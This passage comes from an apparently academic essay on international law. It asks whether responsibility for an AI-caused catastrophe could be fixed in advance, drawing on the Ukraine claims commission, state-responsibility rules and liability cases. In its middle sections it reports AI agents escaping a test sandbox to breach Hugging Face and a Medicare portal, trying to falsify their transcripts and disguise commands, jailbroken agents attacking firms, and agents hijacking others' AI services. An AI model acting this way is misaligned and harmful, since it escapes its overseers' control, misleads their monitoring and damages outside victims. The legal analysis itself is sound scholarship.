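Fransen discusses a competing proposal by Breydo, who divides a working scheme into a method for assessing claims, a source of money, and a mechanism connecting the two. Breydo suggests discounting Russian oil reserves to give Russia a reason to take part. Fransen rejects the plan because it lacks an institution to run it and depends too heavily on American law. That may be right, but Breydo's division makes the gap in the Convention clear, since the states have designed the assessment of claims in detail but have not yet found the money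 to pay them.

An unpaid award still preserves evidence while witnesses are alive and documents are available, and it would give negotiators a figure based on examined claims. It would also let a future fund start paying without first deciding who is owed what. But all these benefits depend on someone eventually providing the money.

### The position in December 2026

The Convention needs 25 ratifications to enter into force, and by early December 2026 it had about half of them. Berset counted 41 signatures and 12 ratifications, the latter from eleven countries and the European Union. He also mentioned 38 signatory countries in the same interview, but LB.ua's count of 40 states plus the EU matches the higher total. Interfax-Ukraine's *Special Tribunal on Russian aggression needs 6 more ratifications to launch* quotes Ukraine's foreign minister as saying that the commission needs thirteen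 more, which also implies twelve so far. Ekonomichna Pravda's *Реєстр збитків*, a 3 December report based on information from Ukraine's justice ministry, gives eleven, perhaps because it leaves out the EU.

Thirty-five states and the EU had signed the treaty by 19 December 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *International Claims Commission To Be Established For Ukraine Reparations* (2026). All thirty-five states belong to the Council of Europe. They include Britain and France but not the United States, although it had joined the Register. Bereziuk's *Compensation for Damage caused by the Russian Aggression* reports that Ukraine's parliament approved ratification on 30 April 2026 with 283 votes. ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026) counts ten ratifications by 1 October and reports that about ten more countries had told Ukraine they would finish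 soon. Germany promised to ratify by the end of the year, according to Ukrinform's *Німеччина завершить ратифікацію участі в Компенсаційній комісії для України до кінця року* (2026).

The ratifying members must also account for at least half of the Register's 2025 budget, or about €3.7 million. Three full months must pass after they meet both conditions, so even if enough states ratified in December 2026, the Convention would not enter into force before 1 April 2027. The assembly must then vote to take over the Register and to set up the panels. Both decisions require a two-thirds majority that includes all the largest contributors to the budget, so any one of those contributors can delay the start of the work. This is a narrower veto than the one Russia holds in the Security Council, which the states avoided.

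Claims have arrived quickly. Mayer Brown reported 86,000 in January 2026, and *Ukrainians counting the cost of war* (Cunningham, 2026) reported 210,000 in November. All the planned categories, which cover individuals, companies and the Ukrainian state, have been open since September, and LB.ua reports that officials expect millions of claims. The Register is slower to check them, and at the end of September it had entered just over 65,000 of the 195,000 received, according to UNN's *Международный Реестр ущерба открыл для подачи все 43 категории заявлений*. An entry means only that a claim meets the conditions for registration.

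Nobody has yet decided how to fund the awards. Irtafax's *Нідерланди ратифікували конвенцію про компенсаційну комісію для України* reports that, according to the Council of Europe in September 2026, states still had to create a compensation fund and work on possible sources of money was continuing.

### A workable substitute?

Fransen argues both for and against the commission. In its favour, she argues that another UNCC is impossible while Russia can veto it, and that the Council of Europe "may well be the only realistic institutional home available". It has staff, a legal framework and enough political agreement to proceed without the Security Council. The Register's record supports her argument, since it has already processed tens of thousands of claims without Russia's help.

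She objects that the commission offers "recognition without enforceable remedies". It can work without Russia until payment is due, but payment depends on Russia, the state least likely to cooperate. She adds that earlier claims bodies, including the UNCC, began work after a conflict had ended, whereas this one may have to start during a war that produces new claims every day. Berset told Ukrinform that he did not yet know how to make the aggressor answer for its crimes, but did not want to sit idle.

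Both assessments seem right, because they concern different stages. The treaty is a good substitute for a Security Council resolution in deciding claims, but hardly a substitute in collecting money. It would settle the common questions before anyone examined an individual claim, probably with more care for independence than the Security Council took in 1991.

The veto therefore did not stop about forty governments from agreeing on a finding of responsibility without the Security Council, which weakens the third premise of the prediction about AI. But they had the advantage that Russian forces had crossed a recognised border in full view, so the General Assembly could call this aggression within a week, without first having to establish who had done it.

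## Establishing who caused an AI catastrophe

The Security Council knew in August 1990 that Iraq's army had invaded Kuwait, and the governments that agreed to hold Russia responsible for invading Ukraine also knew whose army had crossed the border. The first premise of the prediction about AI is that nobody would know who was responsible after an AI catastrophe, because the cause would be disputed.

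Suppose an AI agent disables hospital and payment systems in forty countries. Surgeons cancel operations, pharmacies cannot take payments, and some patients die. Company A developed the underlying model, and company B adapted it for office work. An unknown operator used B's version to set up the agent on servers rented from company C.

Investigators may have to answer four questions, each with different evidence: which system carried out the attack, who instructed it, whose failure allowed it, and whether any state is responsible. The hospitals' logs might show commands arriving faster than a person could type them, and C's records might connect those commands to a rented server. Investigators would need the operator's instructions to the agent to learn what he asked for, but he may have deleted them. They would need A's safety tests and internal messages to judge whether it was careless.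 Holding a state responsible might require proof that an intelligence service had directed the operator, which the service will not volunteer.

A lot depends on where the model was running. If A hosted it, every request from the agent passed through A's computers, and A probably has a record. If A had released it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the operator could have run a copy on C's servers without A knowing.

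The parties may also agree on some questions but not others. A could admit that its model caused the damage but blame B for weakening the safeguards. How A, B and C should share the loss would still be unresolved.

### Breaches that developers traced to themselves

In July 2026 somebody broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had run the attack from start to finish. The company had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but it did not know which model had powered the agents, or even whether that model was hosted or open-weight.

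Four days later, OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source by comparing their records. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI's models had escaped from the closed environment in which they were supposed to take a cybersecurity test. OpenAI (2026) admitted this publicly on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

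Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI set them the test and describes what they did as unintended, so most of the argument would be about whose failure allowed the attack. OpenAI's own report contains considerable evidence against the company. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents getting disallowed internet access. On 27 June, responders linked another alert to a run of the same test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. But the agents also exploited unknown flaws in another company's software, credentials that users had left exposed online, and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. A defendant in a large lawsuit would emphasize these facts to argue that others shared the blame.

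The Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to search its records for similar behaviour, and it found an incident in Australia. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency confirmed the vulnerability five days later.

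OpenAI therefore took nearly eight weeks to identify the source and another four to tell the victim. Even so, Australia might never have found out by itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September, he said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government had brought in the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency, to help with a forensic investigation, but by then OpenAI had already identified its own agent.

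Later disclosures have been faster. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, which let it tell the New South Wales government about another case of improper access within 48 hours. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), which reports his evidence, adds that the AI developer Anthropic had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

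In late July Anthropic announced that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests involving the contractor Irregular. Here too the developer named itself as the source, though the earliest incidents dated from April. Irregular's involvement makes it harder to establish whose failure allowed the breaches, since either company might have been responsible for the faulty set-up.

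Outside researchers have also sometimes linked attacks to OpenAI's agents. *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents* (Deutscher, 2026) reported one such case on 11 September, and *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reported more on 24 September. By then OpenAI had published a detailed account of how its agents behaved, which may have helped researchers know what to look for.

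These cases count against the premise. An AI system's behaviour may be hard to explain, but the system usually leaves far more written evidence than a human burglar does. The developers found the source in days or months, which is soon enough for a claims process that runs for decades.

### Depending on the developer's records

Most of this evidence came from the companies whose models had caused the harm. The best test of how far outsiders can check it is the independent investigation of the Hugging Face breach by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.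 They concluded that about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

OpenAI supplied the records. The investigators could ask for more, and often got it, but they could not search OpenAI's systems or run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flag in the text. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and did not try to confirm its claims.

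The records also had gaps. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on their main message board. Some agents had tried to falsify their own transcripts because they wrongly expected the test's scoring software to read them. Roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries where an agent had disguised the command it was running. All the examples were small and easy to spot. The investigators found no case of an agent successfully deleting a log, but they could not rule it out.

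There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They write that they might not have noticed if the model had misled them.

None of this casts much doubt on the main conclusion, because OpenAI admitted something it had good reason to deny, and Hugging Face's records fit the admission. The gaps matter more to a claimant who has to prove carelessness. According to The Decoder, METR thinks that to establish why agents misbehaved, outside researchers need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A court could order a company in its jurisdiction to provide some of this, but a hospital in one of the other thirty-nine countries might struggle to get it.

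OpenAI also risked fairly little by its admissions. Albanese called the Medicare breach minor, and HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that police had opened no investigation and that nobody expected the company to face consequences. If company A realised that its model had shut down hospitals in forty countries, it might face claims for more than it was worth. Its lawyers would probably advise it to admit nothing, and it would have a strong motive to keep no more logs than the law required. Wijk and colleagues write that even in the Hugging Face case they knew their report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions.

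Legislation can change these incentives. In November 2026 the Australian government accepted every recommendation of a review of the Medicare breach, including mandatory reporting within a fixed time and some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out that until a law is in place, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report.

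A legislature can also give companies a reason to disclose evidence. Under the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, a court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. A mass-claims body could adopt a similar rule for missing logs. That would help against A or B, which have money and a reputation to lose, but not against an operator whom nobody can find.

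### Open-weight models and missing operators

In the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer or its contractor was running the models. Attacks by outsiders are closer to the hypothetical, and security companies described several in the autumn of 2026. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes attacks on at least 19 organisations, which Palo Alto Networks researchers traced to a server in Hong Kong. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* covers a campaign that Malbear Labs discovered. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system that drafted and launched attacks without human involvement.

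| Target | Evidence | Models | What investigators learned about the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 19 organisations, including semiconductor and defence bodies | Material from the attackers' own software | Zhipu's GLM and two DeepSeek models | Probably one person or a small team, with a link to Chinese intelligence collection held with "moderate confidence" |
| A European telecoms provider and 13 organisations it hosted | More than 70 session transcripts in an unprotected directory | DeepSeek Flash | Consistent with a Chinese-origin operator, with no link to a state |
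| French media, entertainment and education websites, apparently | Files on an exposed server | Several commercial and locally run models | Comments in Russian |

In all three cases the investigators identified the kind of models the attacker had used, but they did not publicly name the attacker in any of them. In at least the telecoms and French cases, they learned much of what they knew from files the attackers had carelessly left open to anyone who looked. A more careful attacker would leave less evidence, and the attack would be less likely to appear in a table like this one. The published cases therefore probably make attribution look easier than it is.

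An attacker can also hide behind somebody else's account. Symantec's researchers found an agent designed to seek out poorly protected AI services and run on them at their owners' expense. This gives the operators anonymity as well as free computing power, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* explains. If the operator in the hypothetical had done this, A's logs might lead investigators to the person whose account he had stolen.

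If B's version was open-weight, investigators could still identify it from files on C's servers, provided C copied the files before the operator wiped them. But there might be no central log of its use, and C's customer records might contain only a false name and a cryptocurrency payment. It seems most likely that the world would learn within weeks or months which model had done the damage, but might never learn who had been using it.

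Whether this defeats a prior finding of responsibility depends on whom the finding would name. A finding against the operator would require knowing who he was. But under a strict liability law the finding could name A, and the claims body would need to know only which system acted. If the law required proof that A had been careless, A's internal records would become essential, and the dispute could last for years. So the premise holds much better for unknown attackers than for developers, and how well it holds for developers depends partly on rules that legislatures have yet to write.

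### When the attack counts as a state's own act

The Security Council's finding on Iraq was against a state, so a close equivalent for AI would also have to be against a state. The 2001 Articles on state responsibility provide four main ways to attribute the operator's attack to a state.

If the operator was an officer in a military cyber unit, Article 4, on state organs, would apply however autonomous the agent was. Under Article 7, the attack would count as an act of his state even if he had exceeded his orders, as long as he was acting in his official capacity.

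Article 5 covers people and companies that are not state organs but that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that runs a prison. It would apply if a statute had authorised B to conduct cyber operations for the government and B had been acting in that role, but not if B had only sold software to a ministry.

Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. This rule matters most for hackers with government connections, and the International Court of Justice has set a demanding test for control. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the court found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels. But it held that the contras' violations of the laws of war did not count as American acts, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control"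 of the operations in which they were committed. The court confirmed this test in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia in 2007, rejecting the looser "overall control" standard that the Yugoslavia tribunal had used in the Tadić case. A state can meet that looser standard by financing an armed group and helping to plan its activities in general.

Suppose an intelligence service had paid the operator a salary and given him a list of useful targets, but had not known about this attack. Under the effective control test, the attack probably would not be attributed to the state. If an official had told him to attack the hospitals, it would be. The case is harder if the official asked for data from one hospital and the agent went on to disable thousands. Under the commentary on Article 8, attribution then depends on whether the conduct beyond the instructions was incidental to the mission or clearly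 went beyond it. Lawyers could argue about this for a long time when an agent chooses its own steps. The attackers who targeted Palo Alto Networks' 19 organisations often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal, so even a complete record of the instructions might not settle what they had authorised.

Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. In the Tehran hostages case, the International Court of Justice held that Iran's leaders had turned the militants' occupation of the embassy into an act of the state by endorsing it and keeping it going. A government that merely welcomed the attack on the hospitals would not have adopted it, and few governments would want to claim such an attack as their own.

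Anthropic's announcement of November 2025 shows how much technical and legal attribution can differ. The company said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. It detected the activity in mid-September and could study the attackers' accounts because it hosted the model. China denied involvement, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for others to check its claim.

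Even if Anthropic was right, "state-sponsored" is not a legal category. A sponsor may employ the attackers, which would satisfy Article 4, or only fund them, which the judgment in *Nicaragua* suggests is not enough. A private company can describe its evidence, but it has no authority to decide which applies. Accused governments nearly always deny everything, and the evidence that would settle the matter is often in their own files or in the secret files of a rival. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish, which would make these disputes more common.

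### When a state failed to prevent the attack

The forty countries might have more success with a claim against a state that had no part in the attack but failed to prevent it, most obviously the state where A is based. They would argue that this state breached its duty of due diligence, perhaps by letting A release a dangerous model without safety testing.

This route is attractive because nobody has to identify the operator. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and dozens of sailors died. The International Court of Justice never determined who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. It ordered Albania to pay compensation. The court also allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the direct evidence.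 Claimants who could not obtain A's records, or the files of the regulator that supervised it, would have a similar argument.

Later rulings have applied due diligence to private industry. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill on the river between Uruguay and Argentina, the International Court of Justice said that due diligence includes supervising private operators as well as public ones. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the court said that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate the emissions of private companies under its jurisdiction. The same reasoning seems to apply to AI, though neither decision was about it.

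Governments disagree about how far this duty extends to cyberspace. In statements published by a UN group of experts in 2021, the United States and Britain doubted that there was enough state practice to establish a general obligation of due diligence in cyberspace. The claimants might reply that the duty not to let one's territory be used to harm other states is much older than computers. But the American doubts would matter a great deal in practice, because several of the leading developers are based in the United States.

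The claimants would also have to show what the state knew or should have known. At OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not grasp in early July that the agents were communicating with each other, so a government regulator could plausibly say that it did not know either. The claimants could answer that the regulator did not know because it had never required developers to report such things. That argument would probably get stronger as more countries adopted reporting rules like those Australia is planning, because a state without such rules would look more careless by comparison.

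The parties would also dispute what counts as reasonable care. A state that had banned dangerous releases and employed inspectors would have a good defence, even if A had deceived the inspectors, while a state with no rules would have a poor one. Most states would fall in between, with a voluntary code or a law not yet in force, and a tribunal would have to decide whether a careful government would have done more.

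Even a clear breach might not lead to compensation. In the 2007 genocide case, the court found that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica. It awarded Bosnia no money, because it could not be sufficiently certain that the massacre would have been averted if Serbia had complied. The forty countries could face the same difficulty if A's home state showed that the operator could have done as much damage with another developer's model.

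## Dividing responsibility among several developers

A company that contributed to the attack on the hospitals could still argue, after investigators had reconstructed every step, that the attack would have happened anyway or that other companies contributed more. The second premise of the prediction about AI is that such arguments from several developers would prevent any single finding of responsibility. We can test this premise by assuming that nobody disputes the facts. The operator ran B's version of A's model on C's servers, A had skipped a safety test, B had removed a safeguard, and C had ignored two warnings about the operator's account.

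### Would the loss have happened anyway?

Courts usually start by asking whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's conduct (the but-for test). How well the test works depends on how the different contributions combine to cause the loss.

Sometimes the harm would not have happened without every company's failure. Suppose A would have held the model back if it had run the test, B's safeguard would have blocked the operator's instructions, and C would have closed the account if it had read the warnings. If any one of the three companies had not failed, the hospitals would have kept running, so under the but-for test all three caused the loss. But each failure was a cause of the whole loss, so causation alone cannot determine shares of, say, 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Somebody has to choose another measure, such as how careless each company was.

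The but-for test fails when each contribution was enough by itself to cause the harm, as when either the embargo or the Iraqi troops in the port would have stopped the freighter from delivering its rice to Kuwait. Suppose the operator had launched two agents at the same moment, one using A's model and the other using a model from a rival, D, and either would have disabled the hospitals. The test would wrongly clear both developers. Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues (2020), in *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, give the example of American and Iraqi forces bombing the same Syrian hospital simultaneously. They suggest asking instead whether each contribution would have been enough to cause the injury.

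They also describe a broader test, which a contribution meets if it was a necessary part of some set of contributions that together were enough to cause the harm. In their example, twenty states pollute equally, and the pollution from fifteen is enough to wipe out a marine species. All twenty states meet the broader test, but none meets the but-for test, because any nineteen of them would have wiped out the species anyway.

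A's home state might avoid paying by showing that the operator could have used D's model instead. A itself could not avoid paying this way, because its model did the damage and D's model played no part in it.

Causation is hardest to prove when each company's carelessness only raised the risk. Suppose the chance of such an attack in a given year would have been 10 per cent even if all three companies had been careful, and each company's carelessness added four percentage points, for a total of 22 per cent. If an attack then happens, the chance that A's carelessness caused it is four in 22, or about 18 per cent, and the same is true of B and C. A court that requires each claim to be more likely than not would dismiss all three, even though there is about a 55 per cent chance that carelessness by one of the companies caused the attack.

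The numbers are invented, and nobody could estimate them so precisely. Better forensic work might not remove the uncertainty about what would have happened if A had run its test, because logs only record actual events.

### What the developers' home states would owe

If the forty countries claimed against the developers' home states, they would start with Article 47 of the 2001 Articles on state responsibility. It allows an injured state to invoke the responsibility of each state responsible for the same internationally wrongful act. The injured state cannot recover more than its loss, and the article leaves open whether a state that pays may claim contributions from the others.

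Article 47 covers only states responsible for the same act. The International Law Commission's commentary (2007) gives examples, such as states that carry out an operation together or act through a joint organ. Australia, Britain and New Zealand jointly administered the Pacific island of Nauru, which later sued Australia alone over that administration, including the mining of its phosphate lands. In 1992 the International Court of Justice let the case go ahead without deciding whether Australia would owe all or only part of the loss. Australia then settled for the full amount of the claim, and the other two governments agreed to contribute.

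A's and B's home states, by contrast, would have committed two separate wrongful acts leading to the same damage, one by failing to supervise A and the other by failing to supervise B. According to the commentary, each state's responsibility then depends on its own conduct and obligations. The commission did not adopt a general rule of joint and several liability, under which claimants can make any one responsible party pay the whole loss.

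However, a state that is separately responsible may still owe full compensation rather than a share. Britain recovered its full claim from Albania over the mines in the Corfu Channel, although Albania had not laid them and the International Law Commission thinks Yugoslavia apparently had. The commission's commentary treats this as the normal result. A state must answer for all the consequences of its wrongful conduct that are not too remote, unless somebody can trace an identifiable part of the injury to another cause alone. The commission thinks this is even clearer when the other cause is a private person. A's home state therefore could not ask to pay less because the operator was a criminal, although the claimants would still have to show that the state's own failure was a cause.

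A 1925 arbitration went further. The crew of an American ship, the *Zafiro*, had taken part in damaging British property, along with Filipino insurgents and others. The tribunal could not separate the crew's share of the damage from the rest, and it did not require Britain to do so. It held the United States liable for all the damage but awarded no interest, because a considerable part was not the crew's doing.

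Nollkaemper and colleagues, in a University of Amsterdam research project, proposed that every state whose wrongful act contributes to an indivisible injury should owe full reparation, unless its contribution was negligible (Principle 10). A state that has paid would be able to recover from the others (Principle 12). The main justification is that victims can rarely bring all the responsible states before one court. The hospitals' governments could instead claim full reparation from whichever home state had accepted a court's jurisdiction.

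These principles are not binding, and they expressly do not distinguish between restating the law and developing it. Two of the decisions that Nollkaemper and colleagues cite for Principle 10 also support it only weakly. One is the UNCC's decision to treat the invasion of Kuwait and the embargo as parallel causes, with Iraq paying in full. Nobody had treated the embargo as a wrongful act, so the decision offers little guidance on cases with two wrongdoers. The other is a 2019 judgment about Srebrenica, in which the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands alone to compensate relatives of men whom its peacekeepers had not allowed to stay in a UN compound. The court limited the award to 10 per cent of the damage because it thought the men would have had a 10 per cent chance of escaping the Bosnian Serb forces if they had stayed. That looks more like liability for lost chances than full reparation.

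The International Court of Justice considered harm with far more contributors in its climate opinion of 23 July 2025. It said that an injured state may invoke the responsibility of any state whose wrongful act damaged the climate, without having to pursue the others. It rejected some governments' argument that the number of polluting and injured states made it difficult, or even impossible, to attribute responsibility. On causation, the court required "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus", to be judged case by case. It rejected both the claim by some participants that climate damage was too diffuse for anyone to prove its cause and the request by others that courts presume the link.

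Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* points out that the opinion is not legally binding, but that all fifteen judges supported it. The court did not say whether each polluter owes the whole loss or a share. It quoted its 2022 judgment on Uganda's war in the Congo, where it said that responsibility should sometimes be divided among those who caused an injury, and accepted that in other situations one of them may have to repair all of it.

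The comparison between climate change and AI is less encouraging for dividing responsibility into shares. The court observed that scientists can determine each state's total contribution to global emissions, which can be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide. There is no similar unit for comparing a skipped test, a missing safeguard and two ignored warnings.

Another part of the opinion supports making a finding of responsibility before claims are decided. The court explained that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act even if the act caused no harm, and that causation must be shown only when somebody claims reparation. An international body could therefore declare that two states had breached their duty to supervise AI developers before anyone decided how much damage each breach had caused. Such a finding would settle less than paragraph 16, in which the Security Council declared Iraq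 liable for losses, not just responsible for a breach.

### What the companies would owe

National courts have more experience dividing losses among companies. Joint and several liability is common where several wrongdoers cause one indivisible harm. Many American states have restricted it, often so that a party with a small share of the fault pays only that share.

Courts have also relaxed the rules on causation for claimants who could not meet them. In *Summers v. Tice* (California, 1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit his eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from, so the court held both hunters liable unless one could show that he was not to blame. Nollkaemper and colleagues cite the case as an example of several bullets hitting the same victim, but it was difficult because only one of the hunters had caused the eye injury.

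*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) extended this approach to an industry. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed tumours. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not identify which one had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each was liable in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took.

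Market-share liability suited the DES cases because the pills were chemically the same. AI models differ in what they can do and in how well their developers have secured them, so a company with half the market may have created much less than half the danger. Market shares are also irrelevant once investigators know whose model the operator used. They might help if the evidence pointed to several near-identical versions of the same open-weight model.

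In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Doctors could not determine which exposure had caused the cancer. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed claims against any employer that had carelessly and materially increased the risk. If a court applied this rule to AI, the hospitals could succeed against A, B and C even though each had added only four percentage points to the chance of an attack.

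*Fairchild* left open how much each employer had to pay. In May 2006, in *Barker v Corus*, the Lords decided that each owed damages only in proportion to the risk it had created. Within three months, Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma and made every responsible employer liable for the whole loss, because it did not want sick workers to lose money when a former employer had gone bankrupt.

A claimant can also ask a defendant for only its share of the costs from the start. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer threatened by flooding, sued the German energy company RWE for 0.47 per cent of his climate-related costs, based on its estimated share of global emissions. A German appeal court dismissed his claim in May 2025 because the danger to his house was too small, but it accepted that such claims were possible in principle. The main obstacle to a similar claim against an AI developer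 would be estimating the developer's share.

Some victims in the European Union will be able to use the Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, under the wording in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). The 1985 directive still covers older products, so the release dates of A's and B's models could matter a great deal.

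When several companies are liable for the same damage, the Directive requires member states to let victims hold them jointly and severally liable. B would be liable if its version was defective, and A might also be liable if the defect lay in the model that B had built into its product. If B had changed the model substantially without A's involvement, A could argue that only B should be liable for the result. A could also escape liability if it had released the model as free, open-source software outside any commercial activity. The Directive probably would not cover C, because renting out ordinary servers is a service rather than a product. The operator's crime would not by itself reduce the liability of a company whose product was defective.

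However, the Directive would leave out many victims. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the Directive covers damage to natural persons, which excludes hospitals and payment companies. EUbusiness lists the covered harms as personal injury, property damage and damage to data. The family of a patient who died could claim, but a shopkeeper whose frozen stock had spoiled could not, because the Directive excludes property that people use only for their work.

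### Who bears the loss when one company cannot pay

Suppose the attack causes losses of $100 billion, and a court sets the companies' shares at 50 per cent for A, 30 for B and 20 for C. B has only $5 billion. If each company owes only its own share, A pays $50 billion, B pays $5 billion and C pays $20 billion. The claimants receive $75 billion, so a hospital with a proven loss of $40 million gets $30 million.

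Under joint and several liability, the claimants can collect B's missing $25 billion from A and C. If those two have enough money, the hospital gets its full $40 million. The table shows how much the outcome depends on which company is short of money.

| Company that can pay only $5 billion | Claimants' total with separate shares | Claimants' total with joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| A, which owes $50 billion | $55 billion | $100 billion, with B and C paying $95 billion |
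| B, which owes $30 billion | $75 billion | $100 billion, with A and C paying $95 billion |
| C, which owes $20 billion | $85 billion | $100 billion, with A and B paying $95 billion |

Joint liability moves the risk of a bankruptcy from the victims to the other companies, and the law still has to decide how those companies divide it. If B cannot pay $25 billion of its share, and A and C split that amount in proportion to their own shares, A pays about $67.9 billion in total and C about $27.1 billion. Without a rule for splitting it, the result depends on whom the claimants pursue. If they collected everything from C, and C then recovered $50 billion from A and $5 billion from B, C would bear $45 billion, more than twice its share. C could fairly object that it only ignored two warnings, though the hospitals could reply that they did even less to cause the loss.

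Joint liability also cannot recover more than the developers can pay between them. If A could pay at most $60 billion and C at most $25 billion, the claimants would receive $90 billion, still more than the $75 billion they would get from separate shares.

### Naming several parties in one finding

A body with the necessary authority could declare A, B and C jointly and severally liable for all direct losses from the attack. Like paragraph 16, this would be a prior finding of responsibility, but it would name three parties.

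The body could pay claimants first and leave the companies to argue about their shares afterwards, much as the three governments worked out their contributions after Australia had settled Nauru's claim. Lawmakers can also set a default rule. Under the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, two states jointly liable for a collision divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish who was more at fault.

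So the second premise is wrong if it means that having several contributors rules out a prior finding, but it is more convincing as a claim that this makes the finding harder to obtain. In 1991 only Iraq had to accept liability, and the UNCC's "either side" rule meant that nobody had to work out the coalition's share of the damage. After the attack on the hospitals, three companies, and perhaps their home states, would have to accept the finding or be bound by it. If each company had an 80 per cent chance of accepting and decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept would be about 51 per cent with three companies and 11 per cent with ten. Real companies would watch each other, which could make unanimous acceptance more likely if one early acceptance put pressure on the rest, or less likely if each waited for the others to commit.

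Under joint liability, claimants need fewer companies to accept, because one rich company can pay everybody. But each company is also less willing to accept, since a company whose own share was $20 billion would risk having to pay the full $100 billion. Companies would accept separate shares more readily, but the claimants would then lose the share of any company that stayed out. A law could avoid much of this problem by channelling liability to one party in advance.

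Several of the difficulties are legal. No settled rule makes states with separate failures each owe the whole loss, and courts differ on how to treat conduct that merely raised the risk. A single court can seldom bind both the companies and their home states. A home state that refused to take part might also invoke *Monetary Gold*, in which the International Court of Justice would not decide a dispute that required a ruling on an absent state. This last obstacle is probably manageable. The court judged Albania without judging Yugoslavia, and it could decide whether A's home state had supervised A without first deciding whether B's had supervised B.

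A statute or treaty could resolve most of the other legal questions in a few sentences by stating a test of causation and a rule for dividing the loss. Getting governments to agree on the test and the rule is a political problem. A's home state might accept that A should pay for its own carelessness, but it would be much less likely to let a foreign body charge A for the debts of a bankrupt company in another country. Yet it might well want joint liability if its own hospitals were among the victims.

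The dispute over shares is partly legal and partly political. Courts regularly compare how careless parties such as A, B and C were. But if the attack could not have happened without all three failures, no investigation can show that A's share is 50 per cent rather than 40, a difference worth $10 billion. A would therefore have good reason to keep contesting its share long after it had accepted the facts.

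## Whether the Security Council could make such a finding about AI

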